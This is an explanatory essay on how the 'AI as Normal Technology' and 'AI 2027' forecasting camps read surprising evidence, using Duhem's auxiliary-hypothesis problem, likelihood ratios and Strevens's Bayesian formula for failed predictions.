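# How rival views of AI's future explain surprising evidence, and how to judge the explanations

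## The two views, and why one surprise rarely refutes either

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) run from upheaval within a few years to gradual change over several decades, and people at both ends mostly follow the same news. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw a path towards AI that improves itself. A week later AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cited a study of 100,000 developers whose code output had also grown eightfold with AI agents, while their releases of finished software had risen by only 30%. The article took this as evidence that people still set the pace, because they decide what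 to build and answer for what they ship.

Neither reading is foolish, but each depends on an assumption. Code is easy to count, but neither side cares about it for its own sake. One reading infers faster AI research from lines of code, which assumes that writing code was what held the research back. The other infers a slow effect on the economy from releases, which assumes that releases are a fair measure of useful output. Much of the disagreement is about assumptions like these, and judging them requires first separating them from each side's central claim.

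### The two core claims

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" misleads people, because Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue that a long chain of causes runs from a better AI model to a changed society. Somebody has to invent a method, such as the large language model, and somebody has to build products with it. People and firms then have to decide to use the products, and often firms have to reorganise and laws and habits have to change. Each stage has its own speed limit. Deployment can make a capability available overnight, but diffusion, in which people and organisations come to use it and change how they work, takes longer.

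In a later guide to the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they state its central claim, which is that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore expect the large effects to take decades even if capabilities keep advancing fast. They think many people already hold this view without having a name for it, including the people they have talked to who are in charge of AI strategy in various industries.

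The best-known holders of the rapid-transformation view are the members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, whose core claim is about AI research, came out in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay later that year, the group wrote that AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* defines the term as the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input.

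In this loop, AI companies use their current models to speed up research, the research yields better models, and the better models take over more of the research. Slow hospitals and cautious regulators do not hold this up, because it happens inside companies that face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI. After enough rounds, the systems are so capable that today's lists of what AI cannot do no longer matter, and people can use the systems to clear the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones. The group revises its dates regularly, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier. Anthropic has come close to the same position, stating that AI systems may be on the cusp of self-improvement.

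The two sides do disagree about how fast models will improve, but the deeper disagreement is about whether a much better AI system could get round the slow parts of the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it could not, and for that reason they hardly discuss self-improvement in their essay. For the AI Futures Project it is the key point. Sudden jumps are not at issue, since the group accepts that the process would be continuous, only very steep. (The teams also agree on a fair amount, as they explained in a joint article that the AI Futures Project lists for November 2025.)

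Readers often take Narayanan and Kapoor for capability sceptics, who doubt that current methods lead to human-level AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* comes close to that position, arguing that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the idea that AI is approaching human intelligence and may soon exceed it. But Narayanan rejects the label. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI's eventual effect on mental work with what earlier industrial revolutions did to mechanical work. An impressive new model is awkward for a capability sceptic but barely affects the normal-technology view. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users, and some of them warmed to the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that they had probably misunderstood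 the view, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have doubts about capability. They hold that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that AI researchers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement. But their view does not rest on these doubts.

### Why a failed prediction does not name the culprit

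Neither core claim alone implies a particular number for 2026. More than a century ago, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued more generally that a physicist can never test one hypothesis in isolation, only a group of them. If the result disagrees with the prediction, the physicist learns that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a review of how beliefs survive contrary evidence, quotes his argument.

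The core claim in such a group is the one its holders give up last. The rest are auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect the core claim to something observable. An astronomer testing a theory of planetary motion relies on assumptions about optics to interpret what the telescope shows. If the instrument changes, the astronomer can replace those assumptions and keep the theory. Duhem applied his point only to physics, but its logic doesn't depend on the subject, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to beliefs of every kind.

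Take the claim that AI will soon transform work, and suppose that somebody derives from it a sharp rise in American labour productivity in 2026. The derivation needs at least these premises:

1. AI will soon be able to do much of what people do at work. (This is the core claim.)
2. By 2026, firms use it for a large share of working hours and have rearranged the work to suit it.
3. It succeeds often enough that checking its output does not eat up the time it saves.
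4. Official statistics register the gain, and in the same year.

If all four premises are true, productivity should jump. If it doesn't, at least one premise is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. A believer can keep the first premise and reject any of the others.

The supporting premises also matter, because each can fail in ways that people have already seen. On adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That range assumes a gain of about 25% per hour of use throughout, so its sevenfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the hours. Anyone who forecast from the 40% alone would have expected a much larger gain. Even heavy use may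 not be enough to raise productivity quickly. The gains from electric dynamos didn't appear in productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around production lines.

A tool can prove unreliable even after a test seems to show that it works. A sepsis-detection tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in the company's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the test but was no help on the ward. As for measurement, AI as Normal Technology discusses a study by Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more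 slowly than it would have without AI. Their method doesn't count self-employment, so when an engineer leaves a job to start a business with AI tools, the data show a job lost to AI.

The other view can survive a surprise in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly in high-stakes work, and medicine was a main example. The AI Futures Project responded with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The prediction appears to have failed, but it assumed that hospitals and regulators decide which tools doctors use, and many doctors had started using ChatGPT without asking. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop that assumption and keep their core claim by arguing that a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has not yet changed how the hospital works. They may be right, but the 76% figure can't settle the question, because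 it counts the doctors who use ChatGPT without measuring how much their work has changed.

The rapid-transformation view also needs an extra assumption to get from its core claim to a date. The AI Futures Project's original model forecast when what the group calls an Automated Coder would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group relied on measurements of AI systems' time horizons by METR, an organisation that tests such systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The group's auxiliary hypothesis is that an AI with a long enough time horizon on METR's coding tasks can replace engineers. If the Automated Coder arrives late, that hypothesis may be wrong rather than the core claim.

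### Neptune and Vulcan

Gershman retells two episodes in the history of astronomy which suggest that all this doesn't let people explain away whatever they like, although it can look that way.

Astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781 and soon found irregularities in its orbit that seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravitation. But predicting an orbit from Newton's law also requires a list of the bodies that pull on the planet. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working independently, kept the law and changed the list. They showed that the gravity of an unknown planet would fully account for the irregularities, and a year later astronomers found the planet, Neptune, with a telescope. Le Verrier and Adams had rescued Newton's theory by replacing an auxiliary hypothesis, the list of bodies, after a failed prediction so that the core claim, the law itself, could survive.

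Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and it was shifting faster than the theory allowed. Le Verrier repeated the approach that had worked before and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it does not. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, predicted exactly the extra shift without an additional planet, so this time the error was in the core claim, Newton's law itself.

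Le Verrier's reasoning about Neptune is hard to distinguish from his reasoning about Vulcan. He was equally competent in both cases, used the same method, and was equally loyal to Newton. If "he is only saving his theory" had been a good objection to Vulcan, it would have been as good an objection to Neptune. The cases differed in what observers found when they looked, and even that took a while to become clear because of the reported sightings of Vulcan. So rescuing a view from a failed prediction doesn't by itself count against the view or the person. How much confidence we should lose in the core claim depends on how probable it and the auxiliary hypothesis were beforehand.

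An earlier success does not settle the next case, though. The discovery of Neptune gave Le Verrier a decent reason to look for Vulcan, but a much weaker reason to believe it existed. Likewise, the forty-year delay with electric dynamos shows that a powerful technology can take decades to yield its benefits, but not that this is happening with AI now. The rapid-transformation side also has an earlier success. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". His predictions about its effects on society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as he later conceded to one of them. His record is some reason to trust his next forecast of what models can do, but less reason to trust his forecast of how quickly the rest of the world will change.

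### Falsifiability in degrees

A theory that could escape every test is usually called unfalsifiable, a term that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he called a theory falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it. The observation need not ever occur, so a true theory can be falsifiable, and a good one should be. "It will rain here tomorrow or it will not" is unfalsifiable because no weather could contradict it. Popper also held that the more a theory rules out, the more falsifiable it is. The claim that planets move in circles rules out more than the claim that they move in ellipses, because every circle is an ellipse but most ellipses are not circles.

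A broad worldview clearly rules out some things, vaguely rules out others and allows the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe worldviews as tight bundles of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another, but some parts of such a bundle can be right while others are wrong.

On the rapid-transformation side, *AI 2027* is the most open to refutation because it was deliberately filled with predictions that could turn out wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable items had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but the project trusts that figure less. At the 65% pace, the scenario's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the project expects slower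 growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. The core claim has not failed, because it allows two to ten years from 2025, and it cannot fail outright until about 2035. Looser statements are even harder to refute. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and added, "We also might not." Because he attached no probability to this, nothing that happens in the year could contradict it.

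The normal-technology view makes fewer predictions that evidence could refute. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their thesis seems almost tautological to people who share it, and they call it a very weak claim. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. Still, they expect transformation to take decades, which rules out a transformed economy in 2030, and when the AI Futures Project asked them about 2027, they predicted it would look pretty much like 2025. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. A fair contest could refute that in a single season, but their causal chain from capability to impact would still stand, just as the other side's two-to-ten-year window survived the slow pace of 2025. On both sides, the core claim depends least on the predictions that can fail soonest.

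## Check first whether the view predicted anything different

A surprising event often doesn't count against a view at all, so before weighing an explanation, it helps to look up what the view predicted beforehand. Its holders owe an explanation if it predicted that the event would not happen, but not if it made no prediction about the event. If the rival view expected the same event, neither side can claim it as evidence against the other.

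The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of the observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If an event has a probability of 80% under the first view and 20% under the second, the ratio is 4, and the event clearly favours the first. If the probabilities are 80% and 75%, the ratio is about 1.07, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If a view's holders made no prediction, there is no probability to use, and they will be tempted to supply a flattering one afterwards.

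### Predictions that did fail

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, held a view that did predict something different. At the start of 2025 he thought very fast progress that year was plausible, because companies were greatly scaling up their training. On that path, models might have reached a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate by August. METR put GPT-5, released that month, at a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

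Greenblatt lowered his odds even though progress in 2025 had been faster than usual, because he had given some weight to a much bigger jump. He estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. As he points out, someone who had expected AI to level off soon after GPT-4 should have raised theirs on the same figures. Whether progress was "fast" matters less here than whether it was faster or slower than each person expected.

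Finding out what somebody expected takes some care. In *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, posted in July 2025, the LessWrong forum user wingspan (2025) examined a public tracker that rated the AI 2027 scenario 100% accurate so far. The predictions marked as correct were obvious ("The better AI agents are expensive"), very general, or already true when the scenario came out, so almost any view of AI would have done as well. Only two predictions in the scenario's first chapter were numerical. Both were benchmark scores for "mid 2025", and the best published results fell short by 10 and 20 percentage points. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that by "mid 2025" he had meant the end of August, but he agreed that the results should nudge people towards slightly longer timelines.

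It also matters whether a scenario describes what its authors think is most likely. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for a strong form of human-level AI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. An uneventful 2027 would make the scenario wrong, but Lifland already considered that outcome more likely. Anyone who accuses him in 2028 of rescuing his view should first check what he had predicted.

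### What both teams expect before 2029

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Over a day and a half, they looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, then brought both teams together to write down what they had in common. Asterisk published the result in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

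Much of the article turns on "strong AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term that people use in many ways. The two teams mean systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. They agree on these expectations, among others:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
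- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unreliable at errands such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Until strong AGI arrives, AI is a normal technology. Industries hand over tasks slowly, and when AI automates one part of AI research, some other part holds the research back.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025.

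A record benchmark score in 2027 favours neither view, and neither does a botched flight booking in 2028, because both teams wrote that they expected results like these. People will still present the score as proof of rapid transformation and the booking as proof that AI is overrated.

The last item is less neutral than it looks, because "probably" covers a wide range of probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI soon, while the *AI 2027* team say they agree "only barely". Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor give an ordinary early 2029 a probability of 97% and the *AI 2027* team give it 60%. These figures are invented, but they fit the wording. The ratio is about 1.6, so an ordinary early 2029 would be modest evidence for the normal-technology view, even though both sides had called it the more likely outcome.

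An observation that doesn't separate the two views can still inform people who hold one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that existing benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't accurately measure the abilities people use them to assess. A perfect score on a set of software problems would not show that AI can replace software engineers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real ability but considers it smaller, and it treats some tests, such as the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close automated research is. A high score on RE-Bench may shift the date *AI 2027* forecasts, but it gives a bystander little reason to prefer the rapid-transformation view to the other.

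The article does name an outcome on which the views differ. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or will no longer be useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They don't think scaling up models in a laboratory can produce such a system, because they expect it to need long feedback from the real world. This is a real concession, but it will be of little help in judging the views before such a system is deployed. Even then the test may be hard to apply, since they have argued elsewhere that people may not know whether somebody has built AGI even after it happens. The joint article's definition is stricter than most, which helps with this problem.

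Could better data on AI research settle the matter sooner? Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's own account of the workshop, doubt it. They describe four ways in which the automation of AI research might go:

1. AI takes over more and more of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, but each round yields too little to drive the next, and progress fizzles out.
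3. AI speeds up some tasks but cannot do others, such as devising whole new research programmes, and the tasks it cannot do set the pace.
4. Researchers keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of work, which AI cannot yet do, so people remain central even if progress is very fast.

In all four cases, AI begins by taking over more of the tasks that researchers do today, so each would lead us to expect a figure like Anthropic's 80% of merged code at this stage. As Toner and colleagues point out, if nobody has yet seen a major bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether there is none or whether it has not yet taken effect.

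Some observations would distinguish the four paths better. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that resist automation. The fourth path predicts they will, while the first predicts human involvement will fall towards zero. But there may be little data on the hardest tasks, such as setting a research direction, until shortly before AI automates everything.

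### GPT-5 and the view that it could not touch

The reaction to GPT-5 shows how quickly people count an event as support for one view without checking whether the rival views predicted anything different. Futurism reported that heavy users of ChatGPT were largely unimpressed. Some complained that the new model seemed cold compared with its flattering predecessor, and OpenAI made older models available again to paying customers. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, though a chatbot's tone is hardly evidence about the future of the economy.

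Peter Wildeford, a forecaster on the rapid-transformation side, wrote in *GPT-5* that the model was an incremental step, "very on-trend" and disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. Whether that explanation is an excuse depends on what the person giving it had forecast. It is a fair report from someone who had forecast a steady trend, because GPT-5 was roughly on that trend, but it would be an excuse from someone who had forecast a leap. Greenblatt, who had thought a leap plausible, lowered his odds in response.

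Narayanan and Kapoor did not count the episode as support for their view, though it seemed to be, and they would have dismissed a breakthrough in the same way. In AI as Normal Technology, they also questioned how good people's evidence could have been if one update to one product changed their minds about the whole course of AI. So no single model release can count for or against their thesis, which they call "almost tautological" to those who share it.

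On a sympathetic reading, if the limits on AI's effects lie in firms, laws and habits, news about models is no reason to reconsider the view. Somebody who blames a traffic jam on a narrow bridge wouldn't reconsider because a faster car came on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor were also consistent, since they didn't claim support for their view when they could easily have done so.

The less sympathetic reading is that they have insulated the thesis from the evidence people discuss most, since by their own account model releases and benchmark results don't count. Other kinds of news may not count for much either. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026), who admires the essay, lists what it treats as normal for a new technology: bubbles, monopolies, job losses, an early period of poor safety, and arms races between attackers and defenders. If all of these are normal,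 either a boom or a crash in AI shares would fit the view.

Both readings have some merit, but the sympathetic one is right about GPT-5. A causal claim about the effects of technology does not have to be revised after every product launch. But then those launches don't count in the claim's favor either, and a supporter who cites a disappointing model as confirmation is claiming support that Narayanan and Kapoor declined.

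Evidence about capabilities can still bear on the thesis, though a new model is little evidence by itself. The two plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. They write that reaching such thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. One could wait until agents can do most of the work in some field, such as handling insurance claims, and then measure how long the industry takes to reorganise itself. If it takes only a year or two, the barriers were weaker than the thesis claims.

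Impressive news can be as irrelevant to judging a view as disappointing news. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied in AI as Normal Technology that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google had reported no check on whether the agents copied existing code. They granted that the run added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. Their objections are reasonable and bear on what agents can do. But defending the normal-technology view did not require them, because the view had never included the claim that agents could not write an operating system.

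### Slow diffusion plays two parts

Both sides expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but this prediction plays a different role in each view. It is part of the normal-technology view's core claim, so if AI spread quickly, most of that view would be wrong.

In the rapid-transformation view, gradual diffusion is an auxiliary hypothesis. The *AI 2027* team accepts in Asterisk that diffusion will be fairly gradual before strong AGI, and uses this to reconcile its core claim with an economy that looks ordinary until then. If diffusion sped up, the team could drop the assumption and keep the core claim, because its argument depends on research inside AI companies. A reader can tell whether such a statement is core or auxiliary by asking what its holder would have to give up if it were false.

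Narayanan told machine-learning researchers in July 2026 that the evidence so far was very consistent with his framework. He was right, but that does not make it evidence against *AI 2027*. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) pointed to growing employment among radiologists and stable employment among translators. He also said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. The *AI 2027* team says that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI, so the two views nearly agree about the period before the break. They disagree about whether the break will come and what would follow it.

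The evidence about radiologists does count against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. About ten years earlier, he had predicted that the profession would be practically extinct within five years. That was a different prediction, and it failed. If he now said that hospitals are slow to change, he would be defending his view with an explanation he added after his prediction failed. Kokotajlo or Lifland could give the same explanation today, but they would be repeating what they wrote in 2025.

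The table shows how each side can read six observations and what it must assume to do so. The readings of AI research are based on Toner and colleagues, whose slower camp overlaps with the normal-technology view but also includes people who expect capabilities to level off. The rapid-transformation reading of Google's operating system follows naturally from that view, though its holders may not have put it forward.

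| Observation | Normal-technology reading, and what it assumes | Rapid-transformation reading, and what it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 disappoints its users | Irrelevant to the speed of change, if products and habits set the pace | On trend, if users had simply expected too much |
| AI beats experts on a benchmark | Says little about jobs, if the test has poor construct validity | Automated research is nearer, if the test resembles research |
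| Agents botch flight bookings | The fault will last, if rare errors are slow to remove | The fault is temporary, if better tools and training remove rare errors |
| AI does a growing share of AI research | A bottleneck is coming, if the remaining tasks are different in kind | Progress will accelerate, if the remaining tasks yield in the same way |
| Agents build an operating system for $916.92 | Unproven, if the long prompt or memorised code did much of the work | Agents can carry out long projects, if the run was typical |
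| Growth is average and unemployment is under 5% (May 2026) | As expected, if the statistics capture AI's effects | As expected before strong AGI, if diffusion is slow until then |

In the row on growth and jobs, unlike the others, both readings depend on slow diffusion, which is a core claim for one side and an auxiliary hypothesis for the other. A few more quarters of ordinary growth will therefore do little to decide between the views. Ordinary growth will begin to count as evidence after the dates by which the rapid-transformation side expects strong AGI.

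## Work out how much a failed prediction should cost the core claim

When a view made a prediction that failed, its holders should become less confident in the core claim. Critics usually want them to give up a lot of confidence, while the holders usually feel they can give up almost none. The right amount depends mostly on how likely people think the core claim is, and how likely they think the auxiliary hypotheses are if the core claim is true. They can write down both probabilities before the result arrives.

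### The formula and the odds rule

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, the philosopher Strevens (2001) showed how to calculate the new level of confidence from these two numbers. Bayesians such as Strevens treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in.

Take the forecast, described earlier, of a sharp rise in American labour productivity in 2026. The core claim, *h*, is that AI will soon be able to do much of what people do at work. The auxiliary, *a*, is the other three premises taken together, about adoption, reliability and measurement. Suppose a believer gives *h* a probability of 0.90 and thinks that, if *h* is true, *a* has a probability of 0.4. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in this section unless they come with a source. But 0.4 is not especially gloomy. Three independent premises with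 a probability of 0.74 each come to about 0.4 together.)

Before the result, the believer's confidence divides into three parts:

- *h* and *a* are both true: 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.36
- *h* is true but *a* is false: 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54
- *h* is false: 0.10

Then productivity stays flat. Since *h* and *a* together implied a jump, the believer has to cross out the 0.36. The other two parts add up to 0.64. If the flat figures fit both equally well, the believer divides each part by 0.64 so that they add up to 1. The new probability of *h* is 0.54 / 0.64, or about 0.84.

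The same steps work for any starting numbers. Write P(*h*) for the probability of the core claim and P(*a*|*h*) for the probability of the auxiliary if the core claim is true. The part to cross out is P(*a*|*h*) × P(*h*), which leaves 1 − P(*a*|*h*)P(*h*). The part in which *h* survives is P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a*|*h*)). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives Strevens's formula:

new P(*h*) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a*|*h*)) / (1 − P(*a*|*h*)P(*h*))

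It is easier to use as a rule about odds, meaning the probability that *h* is true divided by the probability that it is false. The failed prediction shrinks the part in which *h* is true by the factor 1 − P(*a*|*h*) and leaves the part in which *h* is false alone. Scaling up afterwards affects both parts equally, so it drops out of the ratio:

new odds on *h* = old odds on *h* × (1 − P(*a*|*h*))

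The believer started at odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84, as before. The multiplier is the chance, for someone who accepts the core claim, that the auxiliary was wrong.

### Why a believer and a doubter can both keep their views

The next table applies the rule to three people. The last column shows what happens to the auxiliary, assuming the auxiliary was equally likely whether or not the core claim is true.

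| Person | Core claim before | Auxiliary before | Core claim after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Doubter | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Someone who leans towards the core claim and trusts the auxiliary | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

The believer and the doubter agreed about the auxiliary and saw the same flat figures. Both became less confident in the core claim, but neither has a reason to change sides. The believer now thinks the auxiliary was almost certainly false. This looks like an excuse to the doubter, who had a simpler explanation, that the core claim is false, and so hardly needs to revise the auxiliary. Each is reasoning correctly from where they started, so the accusation that the believer is "explaining it away" amounts to their older disagreement about how probable the core claim was.

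The person in the last row can't do this. At 0.60 they were fairly confident in the core claim, but they were even more confident that adoption, reliability and measurement were in order. After the failure their odds fall from 1.5 to 0.3. They might have avoided most of the loss by expressing less confidence in the auxiliary. But after a failure people tend to believe they had doubted it all along, so the formula should use the confidence they held before the result. Gershman makes a related point in defending Bayesian accounts of belief against the charge that they can fit anything. If a researcher measures someone's starting probabilities independently, Bayes' rule permits only one answer afterwards. In experiments of this kind people typically use both their prior beliefs and the evidence, but they often lean too heavily on one of them.

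For example, Ryan Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5, described earlier, multiplied his odds on fully automated AI research by roughly 0.53 for the start of 2029 and about 0.82 for the start of 2033. He was not applying Strevens's rule, but we would expect this pattern from it. A date in 2029 depends heavily on very fast progress in 2025, so the lack of it should lower those odds a lot, while 2033 leaves time to get there by a slower route.

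Under this rule, a refuted prediction never raises confidence in the core claim, because 1 − P(*a*|*h*) is never more than 1. Yet people often become more confident after seeing unwelcome evidence. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one in which it deterred crime and one in which it didn't, and each group ended up more convinced of what it already believed. Gershman describes a later analysis showing that this need not be irrational. Readers who suspect researchers of bias may take the unwelcome study as further evidence of bias, which gives them a reason to discount other unwelcome research too. So someone who says that a failed AI forecast strengthened their view is relying on an additional belief, perhaps about hostile journalists or self-interested companies, and a critic can ask for the evidence for that belief.

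### The cost of repeated surprises

Repeated surprises can make a core claim improbable even when each explanation is reasonable on its own, so a believer who is still at 0.84 after one surprise shouldn't assume the view can survive any number of them. Suppose two more predictions fail, and each depended on a fresh auxiliary with a probability of 0.4. Over the three failures, the odds on the core claim go from 9 to 5.4, 3.24 and then 1.94, and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.84, 0.76 and then 0.66. After a fifth surprise of the same kind, the probability would be 0.41, and the believer should think the core claim is probably false.

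This arithmetic assumes that the auxiliaries are independent if the core claim is true. More exactly, someone who accepts *h* must still give the second auxiliary a probability of 0.4 after learning that the first was false, and the third 0.4 after learning that the first two were. That holds reasonably well if the believer blames slow adoption for the first failure, unreliable agents for the second and a gap in the statistics for the third, but badly if slow adoption explains all three. Flat productivity and few layoffs in 2026 and disappointing profits among AI's customers may all have the same cause, in which case they are closer to one surprise than to three. In the extreme case, where a single false premise was bound to spoil all three predictions, the second and third failures don't lower the believer's probability for *h* any further, and it stays at 0.84.

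People revise stereotypes in a similar way. Gershman cites experiments in which people revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread across many members of the group than when a few members had them all. People can dismiss a few odd members as exceptions with a single assumption, but they need a separate assumption for each contradiction when the contradictions are scattered.

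Rescuing the core claim from one failed prediction can also make the next failure count more heavily against it. Suppose after the first surprise the believer decides that adoption was the whole problem and predicts, with a confidence of 0.8, that the problem will be over by 2027. If productivity is flat in 2027 as well, the odds on the core claim fall from 5.4 to about 1.1, and the believer's confidence in it after two surprises is 0.52 instead of 0.76. Few people put a date on their explanations because of this risk, which is a good reason to respect those who do.

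### Glorious and desperate rescues

Strevens distinguishes "glorious" rescues of a theory from "desperate" ones. In a glorious rescue, the scientist keeps a strong theory and gives up a weak auxiliary hypothesis, as Le Verrier did when he inferred that Neptune existed. In a desperate rescue, the scientist keeps a weak theory by giving up an auxiliary that there was good reason to believe. Whether a rescue is glorious or desperate depends on how probable the core claim was, compared with the auxiliary, before the prediction failed.

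The believer's rescue in the table is glorious, since the probability that the auxiliary was false rises from 0.60 to 0.94. In the last row, the same rescue is desperate. The auxiliary is still more likely true than false after the failure, so anyone who blames it is probably blaming the wrong premise. The wording might be identical in both cases ("adoption takes time"), so readers can't tell from it which kind of rescue they are looking at. A high starting probability also doesn't guarantee that a rescue will succeed, as the search for Vulcan showed.

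The same rescue can be glorious for one person and desperate for another, because they start with different probabilities. A critic who calls a rescue desperate may only be reporting that they already doubted the core claim. To make progress, the two people have to discuss what supports the core claim apart from the failed prediction.

Gershman draws a more general conclusion from the same formula. Psychologists have often taken people's resistance to contrary evidence as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they want to believe. He argues that a perfectly rational person could show the same resistance, because the protection that a strong prior belief gives follows directly from the rules of probability. His argument needs three conditions:

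1. The person starts with a strong belief in the core claim, relative to the auxiliary.
2. Only a few alternative auxiliaries are plausible. Gershman calls this sparsity.
3. Those alternatives predict the surprising result almost with certainty. He calls this determinism.

He thinks people's everyday theories often meet the last two conditions. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw a cause that produced its effect only some of the time. They inferred that something hidden was blocking the effect, rather than putting the failures down to chance. Sparsity also limits how far a clever person can protect a theory by inventing auxiliaries, because a new auxiliary helps only if it had an appreciable probability to begin with.

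Explanations of AI forecasts often fall short of the third condition. Slow adoption makes flat productivity more likely, but productivity could still rise modestly. Suppose the believer thinks figures this flat would appear only 70% of the time even with slow adoption, while the doubter's alternatives still predict flat figures with certainty. The believer's confidence in the core claim should then drop to 0.79 rather than 0.84.

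The first condition deserves more suspicion than Gershman gives it, at least when judging an argument. The formula takes the starting probability as given, so someone who arrived at 0.90 by reading only one side will resist evidence just as firmly as someone who had good reasons for it. Gershman suggests that conspiracy theorists may fit this pattern. He claims only that people's resistance to evidence does not prove they are irrational.

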